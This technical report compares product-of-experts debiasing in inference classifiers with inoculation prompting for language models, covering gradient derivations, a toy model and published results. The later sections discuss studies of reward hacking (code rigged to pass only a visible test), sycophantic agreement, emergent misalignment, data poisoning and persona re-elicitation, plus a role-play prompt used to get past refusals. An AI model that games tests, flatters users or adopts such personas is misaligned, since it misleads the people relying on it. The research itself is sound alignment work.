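# Where the analogy between product-of-experts debiasing and inoculation prompting breaks down

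## Two methods that supply an unwanted pattern in training and then remove it

Product-of-experts debiasing and inoculation prompting are two ways of training a language model on data that contain a pattern its developers do not want it to learn. The first dates from 2019 and came out of work on text classifiers, which sort an input into one of a few categories. The second dates from 2025 and came out of safety research on large language models, which write whole answers. In both methods, the developers add something to the training set-up that already produces the pattern, rather than cleaning the pattern out of the data. They train the model with this addition in place and remove it before anyone uses the model. The reasoning is that the model will not need to learn the pattern if something else already accounts for it.

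The resemblance matters because researchers spent years studying product-of-experts debiasing, the older method. They learned when it works, what its drawbacks are and how to detect its failures. These findings would help people who write inoculation prompts, provided the two methods work alike.

### Shortcuts in natural language inference

Much debiasing research uses a task called natural language inference. A classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) gives the example of the premise "Kids work at computers with a teacher's help" and the hypothesis "There is no teacher in the room". The right label is contradiction,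 and a person finds it by comparing the two sentences.

In some of the large datasets for this task, hypotheses that contain "no", "not" or "nobody" are labeled contradiction far more often than expected by chance. A classifier that has learned only this regularity gets the teacher example right without using the premise. If the premise were "The classroom is empty", the right label would be entailment, but the classifier would still predict contradiction. Such a regularity is a shortcut, a feature of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

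Word overlap is another shortcut. In MNLI, a large inference dataset, pairs that share many words tend to be entailments, so a classifier can learn to count shared words. It will then accept "The lawyer thanked the judge" as following from "The judge thanked the lawyer". An ordinary test set does not expose this, because its items come from the same source as the training data and share its regularities. Researchers therefore build separate test sets on which the shortcut fails. The best known for word overlap is HANS, whose pairs are generated from templates so that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

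### Product-of-experts debiasing, step by step

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) proposed training a classifier alongside a second one that already relies on the shortcut.

1. Train a bias-only model, which predicts the label from the shortcut alone. For negation words its input is the hypothesis without the premise; for word overlap it is a handful of numbers that measure how many words the sentences share.
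2. Freeze the bias-only model, so that later training cannot change it.
3. Train the main model, which sees the whole input, on the combined output of the two.
4. Discard the bias-only model, and test and use the main model alone.

The combination in step 3 is a product of experts, a construction that Geoffrey Hinton published in 2002. Write p_b for the probabilities that the bias-only model gives to the labels and p_m for those of the main model. The combined prediction is

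softmax(log p_b + log p_m)

which amounts to multiplying the two probabilities label by label and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. Training compares this combined prediction with the right label, and only the main model changes in response.

Suppose the hypothesis contains "not", and the bias-only model puts 0.8 on contradiction and 0.1 on each of the other labels. An untrained main model spreads its probability evenly, so the product also puts 0.8 on contradiction. If contradiction is right, the error is already small and the main model changes little. But if entailment is right, the product gives it only 0.1, and the main model must put eight times as much probability on entailment as on contradiction just to make the two equally likely in the product. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs where the shortcut favors the wrong label or no label.

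Clark and colleagues tested this on inference, reading comprehension and questions about pictures. The table gives their percentage scores on each test's usual measure, for ordinary training and for the plain product of experts.

| Test and shortcut | Where the shortcut fails | On ordinary test items |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, word overlap (BERT) | 62.40 → 67.92 | 84.24 → 82.97 |
| HANS, word overlap (older recurrent network) | 50.58 → 53.69 | 78.73 → 76.63 |
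| Adversarial SQuAD, picking the sentence most like the question | 42.54 → 47.17 | 80.61 → 78.63 |
| TriviaQA-CP, the usual kind of answer (questions about places) | 41.23 → 44.42 | 59.27 → 60.02 |
| TriviaQA-CP, the usual kind of answer (questions about people) | 39.69 → 40.58 | 55.26 → 55.20 |
| VQA-CP, the typical answer to a type of question | 39.18 → 39.93 | not reported |

The HANS result with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, illustrates the method's trade-off: the score rose by five and a half points where the shortcut fails and fell by a little over one point where it works. But a simpler baseline did better, reaching 69.19 on HANS by giving each training example less weight the more probability the bias-only model puts on the correct label. Clark and colleagues also saw scores vary considerably between runs. On VQA-CP, the plain product had almost no effect. The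 paper's well-known 12-point gain there comes from an extended version in which the main model learns how far to trust the bias-only model on each input, and the researchers chose a setting for that version by looking at the test set.

They also planted shortcuts by hand for a cleaner measurement. They prefixed each hypothesis with a token that matched the right label 80% of the time, then tested once with the token still informative and once with it random. A classifier that ignores the token should score the same on both tests. Ordinary training gave 86.49% and 69.36%, a gap of 17 points. Product-of-experts training gave 81.32% and 76.27%, a gap of 5 points, so the main model had still learned part of the shortcut that the bias-only model was meant to supply.

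In a harder variant, a second token showed whether the first was reliable, but the bias-only model could not see the second token. This violates the formula's assumption that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label. The product overcorrected on items where the first token was noise. The main model gave the label indicated by that token an average probability of 22.5%, below the one third that a classifier ignoring the token would have given it. During training, the main model had learned to cancel the bias-only model's output on these items, and it continued to do so after that output was removed.

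None of these tests concerns the word "not". Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues provide better evidence on that, using a bias-only model that is given only the hypothesis. They trained it together with the main model instead of beforehand, and kept the bias-only model's own training error from changing any part the two models shared. On SNLI, another large inference dataset, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.53% to 90.11% on the standard test but rose from 80.53% to 82.15% on a "hard" subset, which contains only pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Its accuracy on HANS, averaged over four runs, rose from 61.88% to 66.31%, close to what Clark and colleagues found.

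Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, returned to SNLI with ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter language model. Accuracy fell slightly, from 89.30% to 89.10%. Agreement with the bias-only model, the share of test items on which the two models give the same label, fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

This replicates the aim more than the method, because Mathew does not train on the product. Mathew instead gives each example less weight the more confident the bias-only model is, whichever label it predicts. This also reduces the weight of pairs for which the bias-only model confidently predicts the wrong label, whereas training on the product would emphasize them.

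Even a perfect classifier would agree with the bias-only model whenever that model is right. Mathew gives the bias-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another. Only the lower figure can be correct for this test, because two classifiers that are right on 89.1% and 57.7% of the same items must agree on at least 46.8% of them. A perfect classifier would therefore show 45.8% agreement, about the same as the debiased model. The drop of just under five points is small, but it may be most of the drop that was possible.

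### Inoculation prompting and the Spanish experiment

In 2025, two groups working on language models independently found the same technique, learned of each other's work, and agreed on a shared name for it. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) describes the general procedure. The training data are pairs of prompts and answers, and the answers show both a desired trait and an unwanted one. In one dataset, the answers are Python functions that are properly written as code but designed to pass the one visible test and fail on everything else.

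The developers add to each prompt an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, here code that works only on the given test. They leave the answers unchanged. Then they fine-tune an existing model, which means they continue its training, on the new pairs with the same training objective. The instruction is absent when people later use the model.

The easiest example to follow is in *Inoculation Prompting* by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), one of two papers with that main title. They took school mathematics problems from a standard collection, GSM8K, and had GPT-4o translate the worked answers into Spanish in capital letters. A judge model scored the translations for correctness, and the researchers threw out any below 90 out of 100. For example, a question in English about Natalia selling clips to her friends gets an answer that begins "NATALIA VENDIÓ". Every answer has both traits,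 so the model never sees capital letters without Spanish in this data.

We can treat the capitals as the desired trait and Spanish as the unwanted one. Tan and colleagues added "You always speak in Spanish." to every training example as a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the result. They then tested the model without a system prompt on 100 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of general conversation. GPT-4o judged each reply for language and capitals, and the researchers averaged the results over three training runs.

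When fine-tuned without the inoculation prompt, the model replied in Spanish and in capitals. When fine-tuned with it, the model almost never used Spanish but still often used capitals. Training under "You always capitalize your responses." instead gave a model that wrote Spanish in ordinary letters. Neither inoculated model's combination of traits appeared in any training answer.

The separation was imperfect in GPT-4.1, where the Spanish prompt also weakened the learning of capitals, for what Tan and colleagues call "unclear reasons". They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and report that the problem did not occur there. Their figures only partly support this. The model inoculated against Spanish replied in capitalised English 75% of the time with a neutral prompt that also asked it to be concise, but only 35% of the time with the plain "You are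 a helpful assistant." The model inoculated against capitals gave uncapitalised Spanish 96% and 100% of the time under the same two prompts. How often a model shows the desired trait seems to depend on the trait and on small changes in the wording of a prompt that mentions neither trait.

A finer measurement on the Qwen model shows the two traits diverging during training. The researchers asked questions with one-word answers, such as the common word for H2O, and tracked the probability of "WATER" (capitals, no Spanish) against that of "Agua" (Spanish, no capitals). Under the Spanish inoculation prompt, the probability of answers like "WATER" rose towards 1, while that of answers like "Agua" levelled off early.

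What the prompt asks for also matters. Wichers and colleagues tested whether any difference between the training and test prompts would work, since a model could tie everything it learned to the unusual training context. Irrelevant instructions, such as a request not to write in C#, performed much worse. Tan and colleagues found the same for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow kind of bad answer. A prompt that closely resembled a working one, but did not mention the bad behaviour, had no protective effect.

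### The analogy as a table and as an argument

Neither group discusses product-of-experts debiasing as related work, and no later paper seems to compare the two methods at length. The entries in the following table come from the papers above, but the matching between them is this report's reconstruction. In the table, "absorber" means whatever supplies the unwanted pattern during training and is then removed.

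| Role | Product-of-experts debiasing | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Absorber | A bias-only model, separate from the main model | An instruction, which acts through the model in training |
| Learner | The main model | The language model itself |
| What the absorber takes up | A link between an input feature and a label, such as "not" and contradiction | A trait of the answer, such as being in Spanish |
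| What the developers remove | The bias-only model and its share of the product | The instruction |
| How they test success | Accuracy on items where the shortcut fails | Frequency of the unwanted and desired traits under a neutral prompt |

The rows match well enough to make the comparison natural, though the first and third contain differences that could matter. As an argument, the analogy has three premises and a conclusion.

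1. During training, the absorber already supplies the unwanted pattern.
2. The error that remains therefore teaches the learner something else.
3. Removing the absorber therefore removes the pattern from the model in use.
4. So findings about one method hold for the other.

Researchers in both fields hold versions of the first two premises about their own method. Clark and colleagues write that once the bias-only model has captured a pattern, the main model has no incentive to learn it. Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt makes the trait less surprising, which removes pressure on the model to change in general. The step from these premises to the conclusion lacks a published defence, and it requires the premises to be true of both methods for the same reasons.

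Researchers can check premise 1 for a bias-only model by measuring how well it predicts the training labels. The nearest equivalent for a prompt is elicitation strength, which is how strongly the prompt produces the unwanted trait in the model before training. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts with higher elicitation strength tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. In a fifth, their prompts elicited no rigged code from a model without instruction training, but training under those prompts still reduced the rigging. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested traits that no prompt could bring out before training, including a cipher the model had never learned. Prompts gave poor protection against these traits, and small sets of added weights that already carried the trait did much better.

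*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) states Premise 2 formally for language models. It treats the trained model as the original model multiplied by a series of classifiers, one for each concept that training rewards. A prompt that asks for a concept supplies that concept's factor in advance, so training teaches only the remainder. The derivation assumes that the rewarded behaviours are statistically independent. Several findings suggest that training does not always teach exactly this remainder: the over-cancelling in Clark and colleagues' two-token test, the weakened capitals in GPT-4.1, and Riché and colleagues' warning that inoculation prompts can also suppress desired traits. Clark and colleagues also point out that examples the bias-only model already handles teach the main model little, which in effect shrinks the training set.

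Most of the recent evidence concerns premise 3. Tan and colleagues noticed early on that an inoculated model could still show the unwanted trait under some later prompts, including one that told it to write secure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a starker case, using data that would lead a model to identify itself as Adolf Hitler if it were trained without inoculation. The inoculation prompt asked for answers that a famous twentieth-century person might have given. The trained models never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so 90% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored.

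*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt revives the trait more strongly when it puts the model into an internal state closer to that of the inoculated training context. The title of Tan and colleagues' paper has also become more cautious. The 2025 title used "suppress" for the later effect of eliciting traits in training, while the conference title, as listed in the references of *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), uses "reduce trait expression". In debiasing, a five-point gap remained in Clark and colleagues' first planted-token test after the bias-only model was removed.

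Evidence on the conclusion has to come from cases that share features of both methods. Added weights and steering vectors, which push a model's internal activations towards a trait, are two such cases, because they can absorb the unwanted pattern but are neither separate classifiers nor instructions. Wichers and colleagues also ran an experiment that combines a debiasing problem with an inoculation prompt. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews on data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score. Ambiance was therefore a shortcut in the debiasing sense, a feature of the input that predicts a label, and they countered it with a sentence in the prompt.

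## The shared mathematics and the assumption it needs

An inoculation prompt, such as a sentence about ambiance, has little in common with a bias-only model. If the two do the same job, they do it by changing the error signal that reaches the rest of the model. For product-of-experts debiasing, we can write that signal down exactly and then see how much of the derivation still holds when a prompt replaces the bias-only model.

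### The gradient on the main model

Training a classifier reduces a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the right label. The gradient of the loss measures how much the loss would change if a number inside the classifier changed slightly. Training uses the gradient to move each number in the direction that lowers the loss.

A classifier first computes a score for each label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Write m_j for the main model's logit for label j, p_b,j for the bias-only model's probability for that label, and q_j for the combined probability. When the right label is y, the loss is

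−log q_y = −(m_y + log p_b,y) + log Σ_k exp(m_k + log p_b,k)

Differentiating the first part with respect to m_j gives −1 for the right label and 0 for the others. Differentiating the second part gives q_j. The bias-only model adds no term of its own, because it is frozen. The gradient is therefore

∂loss/∂m_j = q_j − t_j

where t_j is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. This is the combined probability minus the label. Ordinary training has the same formula, with the main model's own probability in place of q_j, so the bias-only model affects the main model only by shifting that probability.

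For the earlier hypothesis with "not", the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each, while the main model still gives all three labels equal probability. The table shows t_j − q_j, the push on each logit. A positive number means that training raises the logit.

| Right label | Training | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
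| Contradiction | Ordinary | +0.667 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| Contradiction | Product of experts | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Entailment | Ordinary | −0.333 | +0.667 | −0.333 |
| Entailment | Product of experts | −0.8 | +0.9 | −0.1 |

The push towards a correct "contradiction" falls from 0.667 to 0.2, and the push towards a correct "entailment" rises from 0.667 to 0.9.

The main model learns about "not" from the average push over many such examples. Suppose that 80% of them are contradictions and 10% have each of the other two labels. In ordinary training, the average push on contradiction is 0.8 × 0.667 − 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.467, so the main model starts to associate "not" with contradiction. With the bias-only model in place, the average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so the main model learns nothing from the word "not" alone.

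The cancellation is exact only if the bias-only model's confidence matches the data. If it gave contradiction a probability of 0.6, an average push of 0.2 towards contradiction would remain. At 0.95, the average push would be 0.15 away from contradiction, and the main model would learn to avoid the label.

In *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (2020), Sanh, Wolf and colleagues analysed the gradient for two labels, where each model needs only one logit. That logit is the log-odds of the positive label, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other label's. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, 4 to 98.2% and −4 to 1.8%. If the main model's logit is m and the bias-only model's is w, the combined logit is m + w, and w stays fixed while the main model trains.

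When w is 0, the main model trains as usual. When the positive label is right, a high w makes the push on m shrink toward zero early, while a very low w keeps the push going even after the main model predicts that label well. For instance, with m = 5, the main model alone would give the right label a probability of 99.3%, and the push would be only 0.007 in ordinary training but 0.5 with w = −5.

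The gradient describes what training does, but not why multiplying the two sets of probabilities is the right way to combine them. Clark and colleagues justify it with Bayes' rule. Let c be the label, b the shortcut and r everything else in the input. If b and r are independent once the label is known, then

p(c | r, b) ∝ p(c | r) · p(c | b) / p(c)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The bias-only model supplies p(c | b), which leaves p(c | r) for the main model, and that is the prediction the developers want to keep. Clark and colleagues drop the division by p(c). In their inference data the labels are about equally common, and in the picture questions they want to remove any preference for common answers anyway.

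### Explaining away a concept in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues reach a similar product for language models from a standard result about training on rewards. A language model gives each answer y to an input x some probability π(y | x). Suppose that training raises a reward r(x, y), while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point, π0. The best model under this objective is

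π*(y | x) ∝ π0(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Writing the reward as log c_1 + log c_2 + …, with one classifier score for each rewarded concept, gives the product of classifiers mentioned earlier:

π*(y | x) ∝ π0(y | x) · c_1(x, y)^(1/β) · c_2(x, y)^(1/β) · …

If one of these concepts is unwanted, the developers can try to explain it away. The term comes from probability theory: once a known cause accounts for some evidence, the evidence no longer supports the other possible causes. An inoculation prompt is meant to be the known cause. Bhalla and colleagues measure how much of an answer it accounts for by the score

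A(x, y) = log π0(y | x, prompt) − log π0(y | x, neutral)

Training on the same answers under the prompt then has a smaller implicit reward, the residual

r(x, y) − β · A(x, y)

up to a term that does not depend on the answer. For example, suppose that a certain Spanish answer has a probability of one in a million under a neutral prompt and one in a thousand under an instruction to speak Spanish. A is then log 1,000, or about 6.9. If the answer has a probability of one in a hundred in the training data, its implicit reward is β log 10,000, about 9.2β, in the neutral context. Under the instruction it is β log 10, about 2.3β, which is the difference between the two.

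An answer's log-probability under the prompt is its log-probability in the neutral context plus A, so A takes the place of log p_b in the product of experts used for debiasing. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) confirm by measurement that inoculation prompts lower a model's loss on answers that show the trait.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea by poisoning the training data of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They chose five traits: using the word "goblin" in explanations, performative cheerfulness, refusing to take positions, bureaucratic formality and overconfidence. For each trait they made two changes to the data.

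- They rewrote about 87,000 ordinary training answers, roughly 5% of the total, so that they showed the trait.
- They replaced about 5% of the pairs used for preference training, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. In the 13,680 new pairs, the preferred answer had the trait and the rejected one did not.

The model picked up the traits from the poisoned data. With the goblin data, for example, half of its answers on one set of test tasks mentioned goblins. The researchers then repeated the preference training, using one of four countermeasures each time. For inoculation prompting, they added an instruction to the preferred answers only, such as a request for three to six goblin metaphors per answer. The other countermeasures were steering the model's activations, subtracting a score for the trait from the reward, and leaving out individual words that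 showed the trait. Inoculation prompting, steering and changing the reward all reduced the traits substantially, by amounts that varied from trait to trait. Leaving out words was less reliable for diffuse traits like overconfidence.

Such different interventions had similar effects, which supports the theory. But the experiment measured how often the traits appeared, and did not test whether prompts with a larger A left proportionally less of the trait behind.

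The method did worse on unpoisoned data. Preference training on a public dataset had made several models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent this. They left inoculation prompting out of their results because they "could not get consistent (and often any) improvements" from it. They also tried to suppress individual formatting habits, such as bold type or emojis, and found that most interventions suppressed the other habits too. They attribute this to a failure of their independence assumption, since a model that uses a lot of bold type also tends to use tables and emojis. As in Clark and colleagues' two-token test, the product stops separating the wanted from the unwanted when its independence assumption fails.

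### What freezing the bias-only model guarantees

The shared mathematics also assumes that A stays fixed during training, which debiasing usually satisfies by construction. Bhalla and colleagues compute A from π0, the model before training. The relation between the two contexts still holds at every later point, since it only restates the definition of A, but A has to be recomputed because the weights have changed.

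Training under the prompt fits the model's prompted answers to the data. The model's behavior in the neutral context then depends on A at the end of training. If A has not changed, the neutral model has learned exactly the residual. If A has grown, the neutral model has learned less, and the prompt accounts for the rest.

Freezing the bias-only model rules this out in debiasing. Inoculation prompting has no comparable way to hold A fixed, because the same weights produce both the neutral and the prompted answers.

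Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, distinguish debiasing methods that train the bias-only model first and freeze it from those that train both models together, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did. Even in joint training, the bias-only model is typically given only the shortcut, which limits what it can take over from the main model. A prompted language model, by contrast, can use the whole input and all of its weights.

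The extended version of Clark and colleagues' method comes closer to a prompt. It combines the two models as

softmax(log p_m + g(x) · log p_b)

where g(x) is a weight of zero or more that the main model learns to set for each input. In the two-token test, where the plain product overcorrected, the extended version set g to 0.00 when the second token marked the first as noise, and to 1.91 on average otherwise. The main model then gave the label indicated by a noise token an average probability of 34.5%, close to the ideal third. But the main model could also set g to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. Clark and colleagues saw this happen in some experiments, and added a penalty to discourage it. So an absorber whose strength can change may work better than a fixed one, or it may stop absorbing altogether.

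### A toy model of a prompt whose effect can change

This report introduces a toy model here of a single trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as being in Spanish. Let d be the log-odds of the trait in the neutral context, which is the language model's default tendency. Let d + a be the log-odds under the inoculation prompt, so a is the prompt's effect.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give some grounds for adding d and a. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 question-and-answer examples of a persona, such as a narcissistic one, and measured the probability that its next answer would fit the persona. They also steered its activations towards the persona by varying amounts. A formula in which the starting tendency, the examples and the steering each add to the log-odds had an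 average correlation of 0.98 with held-out data across five personas. However, their prompts were examples rather than instructions. The model's weights also never changed, so the result supports writing d + a at any one moment but is not evidence that a stays the same during training.

Suppose d starts at −4, so the untrained model shows the trait in 1.8% of its answers, and the training data shows it 98.2% of the time, which is log-odds of 4. Training continues until the prompted model matches the data, when d + a = 4.

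Every training example includes the prompt, so the data determine only the sum of d and a. The gradient is also the same for both. How the change divides between them depends on how fast each one learns. If s is the share of the change that goes to d, then after training

d = −4 + s · (8 − a_start)

where a_start is the prompt's effect before training. The expression in brackets is the gap between what the prompted model already does and what the data show. Tan and colleagues describe the same quantity in words when they write that an inoculation prompt narrows the gap between initial and expected trait expression.

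| Prompt in training | a before → after | d after | Default rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 | 98.2% |
| Asks for the trait, a frozen | 6 → 6 | −2 | 11.9% |
| Asks for the trait, a learns as fast as d | 6 → 7 | −3 | 4.7% |
| Irrelevant, a learns as fast as d | 0 → 4 | 0 | 50% |

When a is frozen at 6, the toy model is the same as Sanh and colleagues' two-label case, with d as the main model and a as the bias-only model. The prompted model shows the trait 88.1% of the time before training. Training then closes the remaining gap, which raises the default rate to 11.9%, compared with 98.2% after training without a prompt.

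When a is also trained, it absorbs half of the remaining change, and the default rate ends at 4.7%. A trainable absorber can therefore keep the default rate lower than a frozen one. But it also makes the prompt a stronger trigger, which multiplies the odds of the trait by about 1,100 when a is 7, compared with about 400 when a is 6. Restoring the prompt gives a rate of 98.2% in both cases, because training fits that rate to the data.

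The same process occurs with the irrelevant prompt, although this prompt absorbs nothing at the start. It has no effect before training, but afterwards it raises the rate from 50% to 98.2%. In this process, called conditionalization, the model learns the trait partly as a response to a feature of the training context, so the trait weakens when that feature is absent.

A trainable prompt effect is a disadvantage for the desired trait. Suppose the developers want capital letters and inoculate against Spanish, with a prompt that has no effect on capitals before training. If the prompt's effect on capitals stayed at zero, the model would learn capitals fully and use them 98.2% of the time by default. If that effect changes as fast as the default tendency during training, the default rate of capitals ends at 50%, as with the irrelevant prompt. Making the prompt effect trainable therefore improves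 protection against Spanish but roughly halves the default use of capitals.

### How much the prompt's effect changes in practice

The model assumes equal learning rates for convenience, not because they were measured. Wichers and colleagues published an earlier, more general version that leaves the rate open. They define k as the change in a trait in the neutral context divided by its change under the inoculation prompt. If both changes are measured in log-odds, k equals s. It is 1 if the prompt's effect stays fixed and one half if that effect is learned as fast as the default.

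To estimate k, they collected 3,372 instructions from the web and had GPT-4.1 mini write answers with two traits at once, for example playful and brief. They then fine-tuned the same model on half of these with a prompt that asked for only one of the traits. GPT-4.1 mini also rated the results from 0 to 100 for eight traits, including some that nobody had asked for, such as skepticism. Two pairs of traits with two inoculation prompts each gave 32 estimates, which were consistently close to 1 and somewhat lower where training had a large effect.

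That suggests that the prompts' effects hardly change and that the product of experts is therefore a good approximation. But the estimates use ratings, and Wichers and colleagues warn that k depends on the scale. Suppose that the default rate of a trait rises from 27% to 50% while the prompted rate rises from 88% to 98%. Then k is about 2.3 in percentage points but about 0.5 in log-odds. Still, agreement across 32 estimates makes it less likely that the scale alone produced the result.

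Prompts that do not ask for the trait provide a rougher check. Grant and colleagues trained a model on malicious answers and found that random prompts left 97% of the trait in place and neutral prompts left 95%, while equal learning rates would predict about half. If we treat their scores as rates, the toy model fits when about 85% of the change goes to d. A prompt that starts at a = 6 would then leave a default rate of about 9%, which is closer to the frozen case than to the equal one, so a trainable prompt effect would add only a little protection.

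Wichers and colleagues' equations also predict that inoculation should be complete, leaving the default where it was, if the prompt alone brings out the trait as strongly as the data show it. In the toy model, this means a starting effect of 8. A stronger prompt pushes the default below its starting point. With the prompt's effect *a* frozen at 10, the default rate would fall from 1.8% to 0.2%. The researchers saw one case of this over-inoculation in their experiment.

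Their experiment also shows how a prompt can block a desired trait even if the prompt's effect never changes. When they trained on playful, brief answers and inoculated against brevity, the model became nearly as playful as it does with ordinary training. When they trained on empathetic, playful answers and inoculated against playfulness, the model also failed to learn empathy. Their explanation is that playful answers tend to be empathetic, so asking for playfulness had already made the model's answers somewhat empathetic.

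Developers can detect this problem before training by checking whether the prompt brings out the desired trait, but that check misses conditionalization because it arises during training. The weakened capitalization in Tan and colleagues' GPT-4.1 experiment looks more like conditionalization, since an instruction to speak Spanish is unlikely to produce capital letters by itself.

The toy model has only one trait, whereas a real model has many that share weights and change together. The toy model also treats an answer as a single choice, but a language model writes word by word. Once an answer has begun in Spanish, the words already written make more Spanish likely with or without a prompt, so most of the pressure to learn Spanish may fall on the first few words. Real training can also stop before the prompted model matches the data.

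A prompt's effect can also be partial. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* finds that similarity between internal states predicts whether a trait returns better than similarity in wording does. Later prompts may therefore restore part of *a* without resembling the original text. This evidence is correlational and covers two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gives the clearest sign that training can create a prompt effect. It used inoculation prompts built around an invented token for a quarantined environment, and compared the usual test prompt with three others that hinted at the training context but did not contain the token. Before the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, the rate of misaligned answers was the same under all four prompts, at zero on questions like those in the training data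 and 0.02 on other questions. After fine-tuning, each of the three hints raised the rate. Prompts that negated the original instruction often led to misaligned answers too, although the strength of the effect varied widely between runs. A newly learned prompt effect may thus depend more on whether a particular token is present than on what the prompt means.

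## A language model that serves as its own bias expert

A bias-only model, also called a bias expert, is a separate network, and deleting it does not change the main model's input. An inoculation prompt has no weights of its own, so the language model has to produce the unwanted trait itself while it learns from the data. Inoculation prompting therefore depends on whether the model can show the trait when prompted. Training can also change how the model responds to the prompt, and removing the prompt changes the model's input.

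### Showing the trait on request

A bias-only model can learn a shortcut from scratch, because its developers train it on examples that contain one. A prompt can elicit only what the language model has already learned, so the prompt's elicitation strength matters. The table lists the correlations Wichers and colleagues found between elicitation strength and inoculation success.

| Unwanted trait | Model | Measure of elicitation | Correlation |
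|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores for reviews that mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Accuracy where the shortcut holds, minus accuracy where it is reversed | 0.90 |
| Toxic replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B base | Harassment score from OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.69 |
| Agreement with wrong answers in mathematics | Gemma 2B Instruct | Rate of agreement | 0.57 |
| Rigged code | Mixtral Instruct | Rate of rigged solutions | 0.57 |
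| Rigged code | Qwen 2 7B base | Rate of rigged solutions | None, as no prompt elicited the trait |

These correlations include neutral and unrelated prompts, so they partly reflect the contrast between prompts that mention the trait and prompts that don't. Elicitation strength seems more useful for ruling out bad prompts than for ranking good ones. In the mathematics setting, every prompt that produced no extra agreement failed to inoculate, but three prompts that produced a lot of extra agreement also worked poorly. One prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

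Some prompts in that setting instead instructed the model to praise the user effusively. The trained models praised the user less but still agreed with wrong answers. The prompts thus reduced the trait they described but not a related trait in the same answers, much as a bias-only model for negation words would not reduce reliance on word overlap.

Two results don't fit the pattern. Putting an example of a rigged solution in the prompt elicited no rigged code from Mixtral, but the prompt still worked well for inoculation. Inoculation also worked for Qwen 2 base, even though elicitation failed. This is possibly because elicitation strength counts traits in sampled answers, while the score A from Bhalla and colleagues concerns the probability of the training answers. A prompt could make a rigged answer a thousand times more likely, from one in a million to one in a thousand, and still produce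 none in a hundred samples. Wichers and colleagues measured only the rates, so this is a conjecture. They attribute the Qwen result to a model without instruction training not following the prompt, which explains why elicitation failed but not why inoculation worked.

The distinction between naming a trait and predicting the data also matters in harder cases. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes attempts to inoculate against realistic reward hacks, answers that exploit the scoring method instead of doing the task. Most prompts did not cleanly reduce misbehaviour. The only one that eventually worked borrowed heavily from the prompt used to generate the training data, so it should make those answers likely almost by construction.

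Safety training can also interfere with eliciting the bias from a language model, a problem that doesn't arise with a bias-only model. Riché and colleagues found that their inoculation prompts often failed to elicit either bad advice or emergent misalignment before training, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. They tried ten rephrasings and found that "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" elicited more.

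A strong inoculation prompt, where one is available, can prevent almost all emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compares three strengths of prompt on three 6.9-billion-parameter models. The strong prompt cut the rate of misaligned answers from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

### Placebo prompts, and Alice and Bob

Tan and colleagues tested whether the content of the prompt matters by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which normally causes emergent misalignment. They compared four system prompts:

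- "You are a malicious, evil assistant."
- A longer description of a model whose code often has a subtle error.
- A placebo that kept most of the longer prompt but replaced the error with the remark that users often ask for code.
- A meaningless trigger string.

Of the four prompts, only the malicious one and the description of faulty code worked. Removing any of the four changes the model's input, so a change of input alone cannot explain why only two worked.

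A prompt's effect does not always depend on its obvious meaning. In another experiment, a copy of GPT-4.1 instructed to love owls generated about 30,000 lists of numbers. Fine-tuning on these lists made the model name the owl as its favourite animal about 25% of the time, up from about 10%. A prompt about loving owls and one about hating them both prevented this increase, but one about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the numbers make the word "owl" more prominent in the model, which either owl prompt would account for.

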